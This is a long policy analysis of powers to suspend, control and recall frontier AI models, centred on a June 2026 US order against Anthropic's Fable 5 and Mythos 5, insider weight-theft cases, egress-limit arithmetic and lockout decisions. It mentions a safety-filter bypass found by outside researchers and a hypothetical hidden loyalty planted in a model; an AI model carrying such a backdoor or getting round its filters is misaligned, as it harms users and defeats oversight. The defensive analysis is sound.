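In June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about two of its most powerful models, and within five hours no customer could use either. The department was worried that users could get past the safety filters of a newly released model. Although the department was not pursuing a suspected insider, the episode is the best evidence of how quickly an outside order can take effect when a frontier developer complies.

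### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected cybersecurity partners. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had filters to block hacking requests. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around the filters and told the company. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised this on Thursday during a White House call about something else. Officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day.

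On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m. Eastern time they verbally gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a company source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The deadline passed with the models still running. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a written order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, with penalties attached, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access.

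Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*. Broadly, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality, so it disabled the models for all of them, although Lutnick had not told it to switch anything off.

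Anthropic kept the weights under the order, and its American employees could lawfully go on using both models. If the suspect had been an American chief executive, the order would not have affected their access, but it would have shut out some of the colleagues best placed to notice the misuse. The published times show only when customers lost access, not how quickly Anthropic excluded its foreign staff.

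### How access returned

The two sides disagreed about how serious the problem was. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, said the bypass could make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic replied that Amazon's researchers had found only a few minor software flaws, all already known. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to exploit a flaw, but every other model Anthropic tested, including much weaker ones, could do the same.

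Anthropic's engineers worked with officials for two weeks and trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day, 19 days after the letter. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, faster warnings about misuse and computing power for joint research in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

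Restoring access took nearly three weeks, although cutting it off had taken one evening. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position. While access was cut off, defenders who had done nothing wrong went without a tool for finding flaws in their own systems. An order against a single account would have let them keep using it.

Anthropic also obeyed, and according to the law firm HSF Kramer, it chose to negotiate instead of challenging the controls in court. A company whose chief executive was hiding misuse might have obeyed in public while keeping a private copy of the model running, and officials in Washington would have had no quick way to tell.

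### Whether the order was lawful

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown describes in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. One, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The Commerce Department had never used it before, according to an expert quoted in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The other lets the department tell a company privately that it needs a licence because an item might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China or Russia. This notice, known as an "is informed" letter, takes effect immediately, without public consultation. The department had used one in 2022 to restrict Nvidia's chip sales to China and Russia.

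The main legal doubt is whether a company exports anything when its model answers a question. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Commerce Department advised that remote use of software is not an export if the provider transfers no code or technology. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that existing law does not cover it.

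The government could reply that a user can train an imitation of a model from its answers, so giving access amounts to handing over the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* offers a good counterexample. Showing foreigners in the United States a program's human-readable source code can count as an export, but giving them the machine-readable version does not, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility doesn't create an export, it is hard to see why the possibility of imitating a model should.

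Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers a model's weights to fit export law most clearly, because the file is the technology itself. A control on the weights would stop a company from sending the file abroad or letting foreign staff read it, but would not affect ordinary customers, who never receive it. The control might also exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

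No court has ruled on these questions. Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Four House members wrote to Lutnick asking for his evidence and his criteria for restoring access (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether he had followed the consultation process that the 2018 Act requires before the department identifies an emerging technology. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the department's letter and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). The order therefore stayed in effect for as long as the government wanted, whether or not it was lawful.

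### Other US powers that could reach the weights

*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, from the Institute for Law & AI, surveys the laws that the US government might use to control frontier models without new legislation. The Institute was considering licensing and tracking, not a dispute inside a company, and concluded that existing powers could not provide a full system of oversight. The table applies its findings to weights held by a suspected insider.

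| Power | What it might do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Require a licence at once before weights go abroad or to a foreign employee | Do not keep an American suspect away from the weights |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Block a transfer to a foreign buyer after the president declares an emergency | Needs a threat from abroad; may not cover weights if courts treat them as "informational materials" |
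| Defense Production Act | Make a developer report who holds its weights and how it protects them | No longer includes a power to requisition property |
| Communications Act, section 606(c) | Let the president close or take over some electronic devices, arguably including data centres, in a war or emergency | Courts might not accept that it covers AI systems |
| Conditions on federal contracts | Require a contractor to have an outside key holder | Do not bind a company that takes no federal money |
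| Federal Trade Commission Act | Lead to a settlement that requires audits or the deletion of a model | Works case by case and needs an unfair or deceptive practice |
| Review of foreign investment | Block or unwind a foreign investor's stake | Does not apply to a suspect without foreign backing |

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president influence over industry, looks like the most powerful of the relevant laws. President Biden used its reporting power in 2023 to order developers to disclose who owned and possessed the weights of powerful models, an order President Trump later revoked. The Act also lets the president "allocate" materials, services and facilities for national defence, which in theory could redirect a developer's computing power. But presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, according to a commentary from the Institute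 for Law & AI. Congress let the power to requisition property lapse in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. The rest of the Act was due to expire in September 2026, and the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a bill to renew it.

The Federal Trade Commission has made companies delete models that they built with illegally collected data. Ordering deletion early in an inquiry into an insider would be a mistake, because the weights may be evidence. If someone had given the model a hidden loyalty, investigators would need the weights to find it.

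Contract conditions would be more useful if the government set them in advance, because it could not easily add them during an emergency. An agency that buys a model could require the developer to give an outside party one share of the key and to recognise a lockout procedure. A chief executive would then have to break a federal contract to dismantle the arrangement.

If the conduct may be a crime, investigators can use a more direct tool, the search warrant. A judge who finds probable cause can let agents copy logs and take devices without warning the suspect. After an arrest, a judge can also bar the suspect from the company's systems as a condition of bail. But a warrant lets agents gather evidence of a particular crime without putting anyone in charge of the access list, and secretly misusing a model is not always a crime.

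### What the European AI Office can do

The European Union has a power over models that the United States lacks. Since August 2026, the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and test a model, if necessary with access to the source code. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk. Where necessary, it can also require the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it.

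The Act describes these measures as requests, but a company that ignores one faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" in which the company can offer binding commitments. Companies normally get at least ten working days to respond before a decision, although the Office can shorten this in an emergency. They can challenge a decision in the EU's courts.

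This procedure gives a developer far more protection than Anthropic had in June, but it is much slower in ordinary cases. Its strongest measure is withdrawing a model from the market, which leaves the model on the developer's servers, where a suspected executive could keep using it. These powers may not cover a model that staff use only internally, because the Act regulates models that companies place on the European market. The Office cannot hold the weights or suspend an employee.

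### Attempts to stop developers through the courts

In September 2026, Florida filed a motion against OpenAI, one of the first attempts by a state to have a court restrain a frontier developer. To get a temporary injunction in Florida, a plaintiff normally has to show a substantial likelihood of winning, harm that money could not repair, and a benefit to the public. Courts sometimes presume the harm when a government is enforcing a statute. The motion had not stopped OpenAI's releases by November, when the company released GPT-6.2 Astra.

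On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed a broader lawsuit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* reports that the nonprofits want to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

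At trial, the nonprofits would have to prove their case on the balance of probabilities, a fairly low standard. They would first have to show standing to sue, which in California requires private plaintiffs in these cases to have lost money or property, though an organisation can sometimes count resources it diverted to fight the practice. To stop development before a trial, they would need to persuade a judge that they would probably win and that waiting would do more harm than an injunction. A chief executive's warning shows that the company knew of a danger, but not that a particular model is about to cause one. In early December the case was only three weeks old and had not halted any of the five companies' work.

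Anthropic has proposed a narrower role for judges. In a June essay, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment found unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web, the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Anthropic has promised to rewrite a clause that would override some state laws. The proposal is still a draft.

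"Imminent catastrophic risk" is a demanding test, better suited to banning a product than to suspending a person. The conduct of the executive in the earlier example, who may have used an unfiltered model to profit from an investment, would probably not meet it. Neither would beginning to plant a hidden loyalty, since the harm might be years away. A three-day lockout is easy to reverse, so a judge could reasonably order one on much less evidence.

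### The case for and against the state

Supporters of a government role can cite the events of 12 June. A chief executive can dismiss a head of security and may be able to replace directors, but cannot dismiss the Commerce Secretary. The government can also threaten prison, bind a company's cloud hosts and assess secret intelligence that no private custodian would see. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* is sharply critical of the administration, but accepts that the president may need a temporary power to restrict a dangerous model and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

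Critics mainly object to the secrecy. The government does not publish "is informed" letters, and the public learned of this one from a report by Axios and an announcement by Anthropic. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* points out that such letters are fairly common for chip exports to China, but that no earlier one had been nearly as broad. In August the administration reportedly completed a "voluntary framework" for releasing new models and declined to publish it. Companies have reason to treat the framework as compulsory. On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and waited until July for approval of a wider release.

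Officials may also be in a dispute with a developer. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that applying export controls selectively to a disfavoured company is poor security policy. Amazon's report gave officials a separate reason to act, so the timing doesn't prove retaliation. But without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether officials acted for security or political reasons.

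Worse, the officials who control access may want to misuse the model themselves. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that gives the president's party early access to a new model before an election and denies it to the other party. This scenario is hypothetical, but the Pentagon dispute shows that a government can be both a model's regulator and a customer with its own plans for it. An official with sole custody would be in the same position as a suspected chief executive, and would also have military force available.

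Many of these objections are weaker if the state can only block access and never receives a copy. Lutnick's order only blocked access, and its worst faults were procedural. Unlike a judge's emergency restraining order, it had no end date. No judge reviewed it beforehand, and the government alone decided when it ended. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to require disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. Under such a law, an official could suspend access for a few days, without moving the weights, while a judge examined the evidence.

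### Nationalisation and its limits

The government could go further and take over a developer. The leading case on whether a president can do this alone is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he could not do so without authority from Congress. It noted that two statutes allowed seizures in some circumstances, but the government had not met their conditions. One was the requisition power that lapsed in 1953. The other, part of the law on military conscription, still lets the president take over a plant that refuses a compulsory order for the armed forces, though nobody has tested it on an AI company.

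Congress could pass a new law allowing the government to take a model's weights or the company that owns them, but the Fifth Amendment would still require the government to pay a fair price. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion shortly before the June order. Taking only the weights might cost less than taking the company, though a court would have trouble pricing them because nobody sells them. The amendment also normally entitles owners to a hearing before they lose their property, but courts allow a later hearing in a real emergency.

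The First Amendment's protection of free speech also limits controls on models. In the 1990s courts struck down export rules that stopped people from publishing encryption software. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that weights may get less protection because they instruct a machine and no human can read them. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, hopes to establish that creating, distributing and using frontier AI is protected expression. Ball expects the courts to decide such questions in the end, but thezvi predicts that officials will override, ignore or work around any ruling they find unacceptable. An order that locks one executive out of an internal model would be easier to defend than a ban on publishing a model, because the executive would still be free to speak.

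A government that overcame all these legal obstacles would still depend on staff who could leave, as OpenAI's employees threatened to do in 2023. Foreign researchers might have to leave, because security rules like those in the June order would exclude them.

Staff do not always use this power. About 600 Google employees signed a letter opposing the terms of a Pentagon contract, and Google signed the contract anyway. Andreas Kirsch, whose account thezvi discusses, argues that the employees would have mattered only if they had been willing to strike or resign. A government might therefore keep more of a seized laboratory's staff than their public protests suggested, particularly if it paid them well. But to misuse a model that already worked, it would need only the weights, the hardware and a few engineers willing to run it.

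## How fast weights can be copied and whether copies can be recalled

An insider with a fast connection can copy a model in less time than it takes to call a board meeting. The time depends on the size of the file and the speed of the connection:

t = 8Pb / r

P is the number of parameters, b is the number of bytes per parameter, and r is the speed in bits per second. The 8 converts bytes to bits. Frontier developers do not publish the sizes of their models, so the sizes below are illustrative. One trillion parameters at one byte each make a one-terabyte file.

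| Size of the file | 10 gigabits a second | 100 megabits a second | 1 megabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 terabytes | 7 minutes | 11 hours | 46 days |
| 1 terabyte | 13 minutes | 22 hours | 93 days |
| 4 terabytes | 53 minutes | 3.7 days | 370 days |

A file four times as large takes four times as long to transfer, but a thief can make the file smaller. Rounding each weight from one byte to half a byte halves the time and somewhat lowers the model's quality. Splitting the transfer among ten accounts cuts the time to a tenth, unless the egress limit applies to their combined traffic. The limit doesn't affect someone who can plug in a disk. A portable drive that writes one gigabyte a second could copy the one-terabyte file in about 17 minutes.

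A developer can also use the formula to choose an egress limit. If it expects to need a week to notice and stop a transfer, the limit for a one-terabyte model has to be below about 13 megabits a second. If it expects to need 39 days, the time xAI took to get a restraining order against Xuechen Li, the limit has to be below 2.4 megabits a second. Even a very low limit fails if nobody looks at the traffic. Linwei Ding's main series of uploads from Google lasted 346 days, and a steady transfer of one megabit a second would move 3.7 terabytes in that time.

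### How long real responses took

The table counts days from the act that led to each response. The last row is a legal deadline, not a case.

| Case | Act (day 0) | Discovery | First binding order | Loss of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | First upload, 21 May 2022 | By day 566 for a later batch, day 587 for the rest | Day 595, first FBI search | About day 587 |
| Li, xAI | Alleged copying, 25 July 2025 | Day 17 | Day 39, restraining order | Day 42, deadline for giving up his devices |
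| Alfozan, OpenAI | Recorder placed, about 28 September 2026 | Day 2 | Day 11, arrest | Day 11 at the latest |
| FTX theft | Night of 11 November 2022 | Same night | The day before, in the Bahamas | Over several days, as staff moved the coins |
| Directive to Anthropic | Release of Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | By day 2 | Day 3, 5:21 p.m. | Day 3, about 10 p.m. |
| Seizure under the Defend Trade Secrets Act | Varies | Varies | The judge's order | When officers take the devices; hearing within 7 days of the order |

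The longest gap was the about 566 days Google took to notice any of Ding's uploads. Google then took up to three more weeks to lock him out. In Li's case, xAI took 17 days to discover the copying and another 22 days to get an order.

The two-day figure for OpenAI may be too low. The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026) reports that prosecutors found dozens of recordings of conversations at OpenAI from throughout September, so Alfozan may have been recording for weeks before staff found the first recorder behind the television. Waiting for the arrest also carried a risk, because on 5 October, five days after that discovery, staff found a second recorder in a bag Alfozan had left unattended, according to The Tribune's *Saudi National OpenAI engineer arrested for installing covert audio device*.

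Washington's order to Anthropic took effect the fastest. Willison (2026), a software developer, ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute that evening. The model last responded just before 9:58 p.m. Eastern time, and the next attempt failed at 9:59, 4 hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived. At 10 gigabits a second, an insider could have copied a one-terabyte file 20 times in that period. Officials had already told Anthropic at 1 p.m. to take the models down, so a suspect there would have had about nine hours' warning.

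The FTX case shows that an early order can still be useless, because the thief needed only the keys.

Five cases and one legal deadline are too few to establish a typical response time. The cases also leave out thefts that nobody has noticed, so they probably make discovery look faster than it is. They do show that a delay of more than 18 months can happen at a company with Google's resources. No outside order in these cases took effect within the 13 minutes that a fast copy takes.

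### Harm that comes before any copy

Limiting connection speed does not stop an insider from misusing the model where it runs. An answer of about 750 words is roughly five kilobytes, which takes 0.04 seconds to send at one megabit a second. The executive in the engineer's log had been sending requests about a company for three weeks. If the answers helped the executive trade the company's shares, some of the harm was done before the engineer opened the log.

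Before access ends, somebody has to notice the misuse, find out who has the authority to act, decide what to do, and change the access rules. A company that starts planning after it finds the misuse may spend days finding the right people and reaching a decision. Those steps may take minutes if it has already named the people who can order a lockout, written down how much evidence they need, and tested the lockout. Software could make the first response faster still by pausing an account for an hour when its requests match no registered project, while two people check. The pause would come too late to stop the first answer but could stop later ones.

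Preparation also requires keeping the records. Anthropic requires customers' data from Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days so it can research attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. A similar rule for staff would preserve the three weeks of requests in the engineer's case. But if the misuse went unnoticed for as long as Ding's uploads did, nearly all the records would be gone by the time it was discovered.

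### Deciding on a lockout before the facts are known

Someone has to order a precautionary lockout while the suspicion may still be wrong. The decision depends on three numbers: the probability p that the suspicion is true, the loss L that the lockout would avert if it is true, and the cost C of the lockout, including the harm to a suspect who turns out to be innocent. Without a lockout, the expected loss is pL. With one, the company pays C whether or not the suspect is guilty. It should therefore lock when

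pL > C, or equivalently p > C / L

Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 2% chance that the executive is misusing the model, and that a lockout would prevent a $500 million loss if the suspicion is correct. Then pL is $10 million. Suspending the executive's account for three days might cost $2 million in delayed decisions and damage to the executive's reputation, so the company should do it. Shutting down every machine that runs the model might cost $100 million, which the company could justify only if the probability were above 20%. Under this rule, narrow lockouts can be justified on weaker evidence because they cost less.

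L is mostly guesswork, and no developer has published an estimate of what an insider's misuse would cost. If L were $20 million, the company would need a probability above 10% before it suspended the executive's account. If L were $5 billion, 0.04% would be enough, and an anonymous note with one chance in 2,000 of being right would justify locking out the chief executive. Someone who wants a rival locked out therefore has an incentive to exaggerate the possible harm.

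A monitoring system can catch most misusers and still produce mostly false alarms. If 1,000 people have access to a model and one of them misuses it in a given year, a system that catches 90% of misusers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will produce, on average, 0.9 correct alarms and about 10 false ones. Each alarm then has about an 8% chance of being correct. If colleagues with grudges add ten malicious reports, that chance falls to about 4%. At an L of $500 million, the company should still lock out everyone flagged or reported, even though most of them have done nothing wrong. At $20 million, it should not lock anyone out on the basis of an alarm alone.

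A company can reduce these problems by having someone other than the accuser estimate p, and by agreeing on a rough L for each model before any dispute begins. It can also limit how long a lockout lasts, since the suspicion that justifies a three-day lockout does not justify an open-ended one. In the example, three days cost $2 million, but 30 days at the same daily rate would cost $20 million, which is more than the $10 million expected loss.

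The limit is useful only if somebody reviews the evidence before the lockout expires. If the logs lead investigators to a confidential project that explains the requests, p might fall to 0.1%. The expected loss would then be $500,000, less than the cost of three more days of lockout, so investigators should restore access. If nobody can explain the requests, p might rise to 30% and the expected loss to $150 million, which would justify an extension. A short lockout may avert less of the loss than a long one, so investigators should use the time to copy the logs and replace any keys the executive might know.

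Waiting to be certain would take far longer than three days. The Straits Times reported that prosecutors were still investigating Alfozan 45 days after his arrest.

### The leak of Meta's LLaMA in 2023

When a lockout comes too late, the company has to try to get the copies back. The best-known attempt followed the leak of LLaMA, a family of four language models that Meta announced on 24 February 2023. Meta gave the weights to researchers whose applications it approved. On 3 March, somebody posted a link on the message board 4chan to a torrent, a download in which people receiving a file also pass pieces of it to one another. Somebody else suggested adding the link to Meta's own page for LLaMA's code.

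The four models had about 117 billion parameters in total, stored at two bytes each. At 100 megabits a second, the roughly 235 gigabytes take a little over five hours to download. Meta sent takedown requests to websites that hosted the weights or tools for downloading them. Some complied, but a torrent has no central host that can shut it down. By 10 March a programmer had published software that ran the smallest model on a laptop.

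Because Meta had already given the file to many people outside the company, the leak is weak evidence of how likely weights are to escape from a closely guarded internal store, but much better evidence of what happens once strangers have them. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, write that models with published weights come with "no undo button", because anyone can download and redistribute them indefinitely. They add that licence terms are hard to enforce, citing allegations that people used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit ban. Someone who stole weights would be even less likely to follow a licence than someone who downloaded them legally.

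An insider who has told nobody about a copy may hold the only one outside the company. If so, officers who seize the disk it is on will have recovered everything. Full recovery becomes less likely each time the insider backs up or shares the file.

### Why nobody can prove that no copy is left

Although a proof of retention can show that a company still has a file, no similar test can prove that a person has no copy. Someone who has deleted nine of ten copies can give the same demonstration as someone who has deleted the only copy, because the demonstration doesn't have to involve the tenth.

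Cryptographers can partly verify that a single device has erased a file. An examiner fills the device's entire storage with random data and then checks that the device can return all of it, which leaves no room for the old file. But the examiner has to know the device's true capacity, and the test can't detect copies on other devices.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, deals with the same problem in treaties between states. It lists the "asymmetric burden of proof" for negative claims among the main difficulties of checking compliance.

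By one definition, an agreement is verifiable in theory only if a breach would leave evidence that the other side could discover. A copy of the weights on an unplugged disk leaves no such evidence until somebody uses it.

UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*, citing Fortune, reports that Alfozan's phone held photographs of another recorder and of television panels in other OpenAI premises. OpenAI could look for recorders by inspecting every television it owned, but a developer can't search every disk in the world for stolen weights.

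### What deletion orders and forensic checks achieve

Ding's case shows that a promise of deletion offers little protection. Five weeks after he signed the statement that he had deleted everything, the FBI searched his accounts and found more than 500 of the files, according to the US Department of Justice. Trial evidence showed that he had also downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, and therefore after signing, according to the department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. By 2025 prosecutors had raised the alleged total to more than 1,000 files, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*.

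A forensic examination is much better than a promise that no copies remain. An examiner can often see which disks someone connected to a laptop, which files they opened and which accounts they uploaded to, even after they have deleted the files. A model is also easier to trace than a few hundred documents, because a terabyte of traffic stands out in network records and storage bills. But each trace may lead to another place to search. Prosecutors think Alfozan uploaded at least some of his recordings to Dropbox, which can copy files automatically to any device that uses the account.

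Deletion also destroys evidence, since the stolen file may be the best proof of what the suspect took. In its order against Li, the US District Court for the Northern District of California therefore forbade him to delete anything himself and left deletion to a forensic examination. The court also ordered him to answer xAI's written questions under oath within seven days and to testify under oath within ten, so that xAI could compare his account with what the devices contained.

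With model weights, a court could have an independent examiner copy each device, record the file's checksum, and seal an encrypted copy before erasing the original. If nobody disputes that the weights are unaltered, the checksum and the logs might be enough, and the court could avoid storing a dangerous model for years. If the court must keep a copy, it should divide the encryption key among several holders and set a date for destroying the copy after the last appeal.

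The order should also define success as something an examiner can establish, such as "The examiner found no copy on any listed device or account." That statement is weaker than the confirmation Li needed from xAI, but an examiner can sign it.

Recalling copies held by other people is harder. Mondaq's *XAI V. OpenAI* (2026) explains that under California law, merely possessing a trade secret is not misappropriation. The owner has to show that the other party acquired, disclosed or used it. A developer therefore could not get an order against a rival just because the rival had hired a former employee who had a copy of the weights.

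American courts can order the destruction of goods that infringe copyright and of the equipment used to make them. In January 2024 a law professor writing in The Conversation argued that this power could extend to AI models, though no court had used it that way. Courts can order destruction only if it would not prevent lawful activities and no other remedy would stop the infringement. These orders, like the Federal Trade Commission's deletion orders against companies such as WeightWatchers, work best against an established company that has a known copy and a lot to lose by lying about it. An insider with a copy on a hidden disk has much less reason to comply.

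### What limits the value of a stolen copy

A thief who keeps the file still needs machines to run it. Nvidia's H100 processor has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights of a one-terabyte model takes at least 13 processors, or in practice two servers with eight each. Renting those 16 processors at an assumed $3 an hour each would cost about $1,150 a day, which an executive or a criminal group could easily afford for private use. Serving millions of customers would take far more hardware, and a cloud provider might notice.

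How much skilled help a thief needs depends on what they want to do with the model. A model built for one company's own chips and software may need weeks of work before it runs anywhere else. Improving it, or training a successor, takes the research team the thief left behind. Removing its safety behaviour takes much less skill, and Harack and colleagues estimate that small changes to an existing open model cost only thousands of dollars.

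Copies also lose value as better models appear. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that models with published weights trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. The best open-weight models are still only some months behind, so a stolen frontier model may soon offer little beyond what anyone can download for free. LLaMA lost its exclusivity even faster, because Meta published its successor, Llama 2, in July 2023, less than five months after the leak. If a copy's commercial value halved every six months, it would lose about 30% of that value during a 93-day transfer.

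Ageing does less to reduce the danger a copy poses. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon can still do so after a better model comes out. An insider could also study an old copy for weaknesses that its successor shares, since developers often reuse data and training methods.
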